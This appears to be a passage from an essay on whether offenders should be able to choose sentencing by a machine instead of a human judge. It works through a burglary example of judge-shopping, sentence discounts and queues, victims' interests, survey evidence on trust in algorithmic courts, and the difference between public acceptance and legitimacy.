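The English right also shows that a choice like this can be insecure. In December 2025, with nearly 80,000 cases waiting in the Crown Court, the government announced plans to abolish defendants' right to choose a jury and let the courts decide where to send each case. Its Courts and Tribunals Bill followed in 2026. A government that introduced machine sentencing as an option could later abolish the right to choose a human judge if the queue for one grew too long.

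### Three years for certain

One argument for letting an offender choose is that he is the one who will serve the sentence. People make other serious choices about their own lives, such as whether to have a risky operation, often without having to justify them. The choice Vos raised would let an offender refuse either the machine or the judge.

Letting an offender choose a machine could also protect him from a prejudiced judge. If he thinks a judge is prejudiced against him, he normally has to show a court grounds for replacing her, which is hard when his only evidence is a series of severe but lawful sentences. Choosing the machine would let him avoid her without proving prejudice.

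Suppose 300 burglars have committed equally serious crimes. A third of them will come before a judge who gives two years, a third before one who gives three, and a third before one who gives four. The machine would give every one of them three years.

If the burglars must choose before they know which judge they will get, the average sentence is three years either way, but only the machine guarantees it. A father who would lose his flat if he were away for more than three years might sensibly choose the machine, and a man with no ties might sensibly choose a judge in the hope of a shorter sentence.

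The results change if the burglars know how severe their judge is. Those facing the lenient judge keep her, those facing the severe judge switch to the machine, and the choice makes no difference to the rest. The average sentence falls to (2 + 3 + 3)/3, or about 2.67 years, although the burglaries are no less serious. A burglar whose lawyer doesn't know the local judges would still expect three years, four months more than one whose lawyer does.

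Prosecutors could know the judges too. The table shows what happens if they always want the longer sentence.

| Who can choose the machine | Lenient judge | Middle judge | Severe judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| The defendant | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.67 |
| Either side, without the other's agreement | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both sides, by agreement | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

If both sides have to agree, as in *Singer*, a well-informed prosecutor will refuse the machine when the judge is severe, and a well-informed defendant will refuse it when the judge is lenient, so the machine changes nobody's sentence. If either side can insist on the machine, the effect is the same as making it compulsory. Real prosecutors don't always want the longest sentence, but the example suggests that a machine requiring both sides' agreement might be used as little as the AI arbitrator has been.

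The simplest way to stop people from picking their judge is to make them choose between a human and a machine before the court assigns a judge. This works badly in a small town with only one judge. In 2019, France tried to limit what people know about judges by making it a crime to publish analyses of how named judges decide. Lawyers who appear in the same court every week will know anyway, so a rule like this may mostly keep the information from defendants who can't afford such a lawyer.

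Making the choice blind also removes much of its appeal, because an offender can't avoid a particular severe judge without knowing who she is. Whether the drop to 2.67 years is a problem depends on whether the four-year sentence is just. If it is unjust, the choice saves a hundred people from injustice, although dealing with the judge would be better because it would save everyone who comes before her. If two, three and four years are all fair sentences for the burglary, the choice only gives shorter sentences to people with good lawyers.

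### What the choice gives away

An offender with strong personal mitigation may have good reason to prefer a judge. *Big Data, Machine Judges, and the Legitimacy of the Criminal Justice System* (Simmons, 2018) describes the case of Milton Fosque, whom a Pennsylvania court convicted of drunk driving for the third time. A risk-assessment tool that the state had just adopted would have put his chance of reoffending at 49 per cent, partly because he was a man who lived in a city. Fosque objected that the tool would ignore how long he had stayed sober since his arrest. The judge sentenced him without it to one year in jail, the minimum in a range of one to five years.

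If people like Fosque mostly choose judges, choosing the machine starts to look like an admission. Suppose a judge gives burglars two years if they have strong mitigation and three and a half if they have none, while the machine still gives everyone three because it can't tell the difference. The burglars with strong mitigation choose the judge and the others choose the machine. A parole board, or anyone else who later reads in a prisoner's file that a machine sentenced him, can then guess that he had little mitigation.

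The machine's sentence might not stay at three years either. Officials would eventually notice that judges would have given three and a half years to everyone who chose the machine, and they might raise its sentence to match. The burglars would then gain nothing by choosing it.

This would be most unfair to people who avoided the judge for some other reason. A man with a stammer may dread speaking in open court, and a black defendant may have heard that the judge is harder on black defendants. Courts could reduce the harm by keeping the choice out of the file and forbidding anyone to draw conclusions from it. In 1965, the US Supreme Court similarly barred prosecutors and judges from inviting juries to treat a defendant's refusal to testify as evidence of guilt.

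### Discounts and queues

People can be formally free to choose and still have little real choice. If a defendant has already spent four months in jail waiting for a hearing, and will probably get a sentence of about that length, being sentenced by a machine this afternoon would probably mean going home today. He might choose the machine even if he thought it was unfair, and even if he was thinking of withdrawing a guilty plea he should never have made.

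Sentence discounts would have a similar effect. English courts already take up to a third off a sentence for an early guilty plea, and a government that wanted to save judges' time could offer a tenth off for choosing the machine. In the burglary example, the machine's sentence would fall to 2.7 years, while a burglar who chose blind and wanted a human judge would still expect three years, nearly four months more.

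Plea bargains show that the law can tolerate some of this. In *Natsvlishvili and Togonidze v Georgia* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a plea bargain, but said that the defendant must agree voluntarily, with full knowledge of the facts and the legal consequences, and that a court must be able to review both the bargain and how the two sides reached it. A similar rule for machine sentencing would require a judge to ask each offender why he chose the machine and check that he had talked to a lawyer. If a judge did this properly for every burglar, much of the saving would disappear. I would still require it for anyone facing prison, because the pressure is greatest on people who are already in jail.

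A discount for choosing the machine would be hard to defend if it were larger than the machine's real advantages. The butcher in *Deweer* also had a choice in a sense, but it was unfair because the payment was so modest compared with the closure of his shop.

Even an offender who chooses freely and with good advice is also choosing for other people. *Justice by Algorithm* argued that a sentence is meant to express the community's blame. If so, it isn't obvious that the offender may excuse the community from delivering that blame in person. A woman whose house he burgled may have prepared a statement about lying awake at night and want somebody to hear it. If he chose to be sentenced by a program, it could take her statement into account, but his choice would mean that no judge listened to her.

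Giving every victim a veto would go too far, since it would make the offender's treatment depend on who the victim was. A court could instead hold the hearing in front of a judge, let the victim speak, and use the machine only to set the length of the sentence. That would help the victim more than it would satisfy the argument about blame, because the length of a sentence also conveys blame. The offender's choice should count for more in minor offences that end in a fine, because there is usually less to condemn and less pressure to accept whatever is quickest.

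### What people say they want

Most surveys find that people prefer human judges, but by less than one might expect. Gizem Yalcin and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (2022), ran two experiments with 1,822 people and pooled results from 3,039. Participants expected an algorithm to be quicker and cheaper, but they trusted a human judge more and were more willing to go to court if a human would decide. They trusted the algorithm especially little in emotionally complicated cases, and more in simple or technical ones. These results fit Vos's range of decisions, from pensions to life support, better than his own guesses about public opinion did.

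In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that ordinary Americans rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than proceedings before an AI. The gap shrank, and in some comparisons seemed to vanish, when the AI gave the parties a hearing and explained its decision in a way people could follow. People's doubts were more about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than about whether it would let them have their say or understand their point of view.

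This finding is a problem for any argument for human judges that rests on public feeling. If people distrust machines mainly because they expect mistakes, their distrust may fade as machines improve. The finding also suggests that a human court that gives no hearing and no clear reasons has little advantage over a machine.

Simmons gave about 600 people online a case in which a man was arrested for armed robbery and a judge set his bail at either $4,000 or $20,000. Half of them read that the judge had accepted a computer program's recommendation. The table shows how many thought the process had treated the defendant very or somewhat fairly.

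| | $4,000 bail | $20,000 bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 84% | 81% |
| Judge who followed a program | 80% | 83% |

The program made almost no difference. Of the 60 people who mentioned the computer in their comments, 43 thought it had made the process fairer. But Simmons had described it as highly accurate, and nobody saw it make a mistake. He warns that the result might not hold if no human judge were involved.

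Neither Simmons's respondents nor the people in the other experiments were facing jail. Simmons thinks actual defendants may be harder to convince, because a program gives them little chance to take part and they may not see it as neutral. *Would you rather be sentenced by a human or a machine?*, a post on the Leiden Law Blog, says that many people prefer a human sentencer, but gives no figures. All three studies were also done before most people had talked to a capable chatbot. Vos said in Sydney that almost every litigant now takes a legal problem to one before seeing a lawyer. So people want a machine's opinion, but we can't assume they would want it to decide their case.

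The best evidence would come from offering real litigants a real choice and recording what they chose and how they felt afterwards. The AI arbitrator could have supplied some of this evidence, but so far few parties seem to have wanted to be among the first to use it.

### Whether acceptance makes it right

Simmons uses "legitimacy" to mean that people regard a process as fair. The word can also mean that people ought to obey a decision, and that doesn't depend on public opinion. Even if 90 per cent of people said they would accept a machine judge, it wouldn't follow that they ought to obey one. Many people have accepted rigged trials, and a fair verdict against a popular defendant may have hardly any support.

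Simmons's own survey gives a reason to be careful, because people's idea of a fair bail amount moved towards whatever the court had set. A separate group who hadn't heard any figure said they would have set a median of $10,000. Those who had heard that the court set $4,000 gave $8,000, and those who had heard $20,000 gave $20,000, whether or not a program was involved. If machines had been setting bail for ten years, a survey would probably find that most people thought their decisions about right, partly because the machines had made them.

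Public acceptance still has some value because people are more likely to obey courts they think are fair. A court that most people despised would have to rely on force. This gives governments a reason to want acceptance, but a good advertising campaign could produce it without improving any decisions.

Consent from the people in the case carries more weight. If the roofer and the builder both understood what the AI arbitrator was and freely chose it, the builder can't fairly complain, after losing, that a machine helped to decide. She can still complain if the software ignored her evidence, because she agreed to a process, not to every possible result. Her consent also can't bind anyone else, such as a family living under the roof. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) itself doesn't rely on consent alone. *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, which it published in June 2026, says that human judgment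 is what "gives the process legitimacy".
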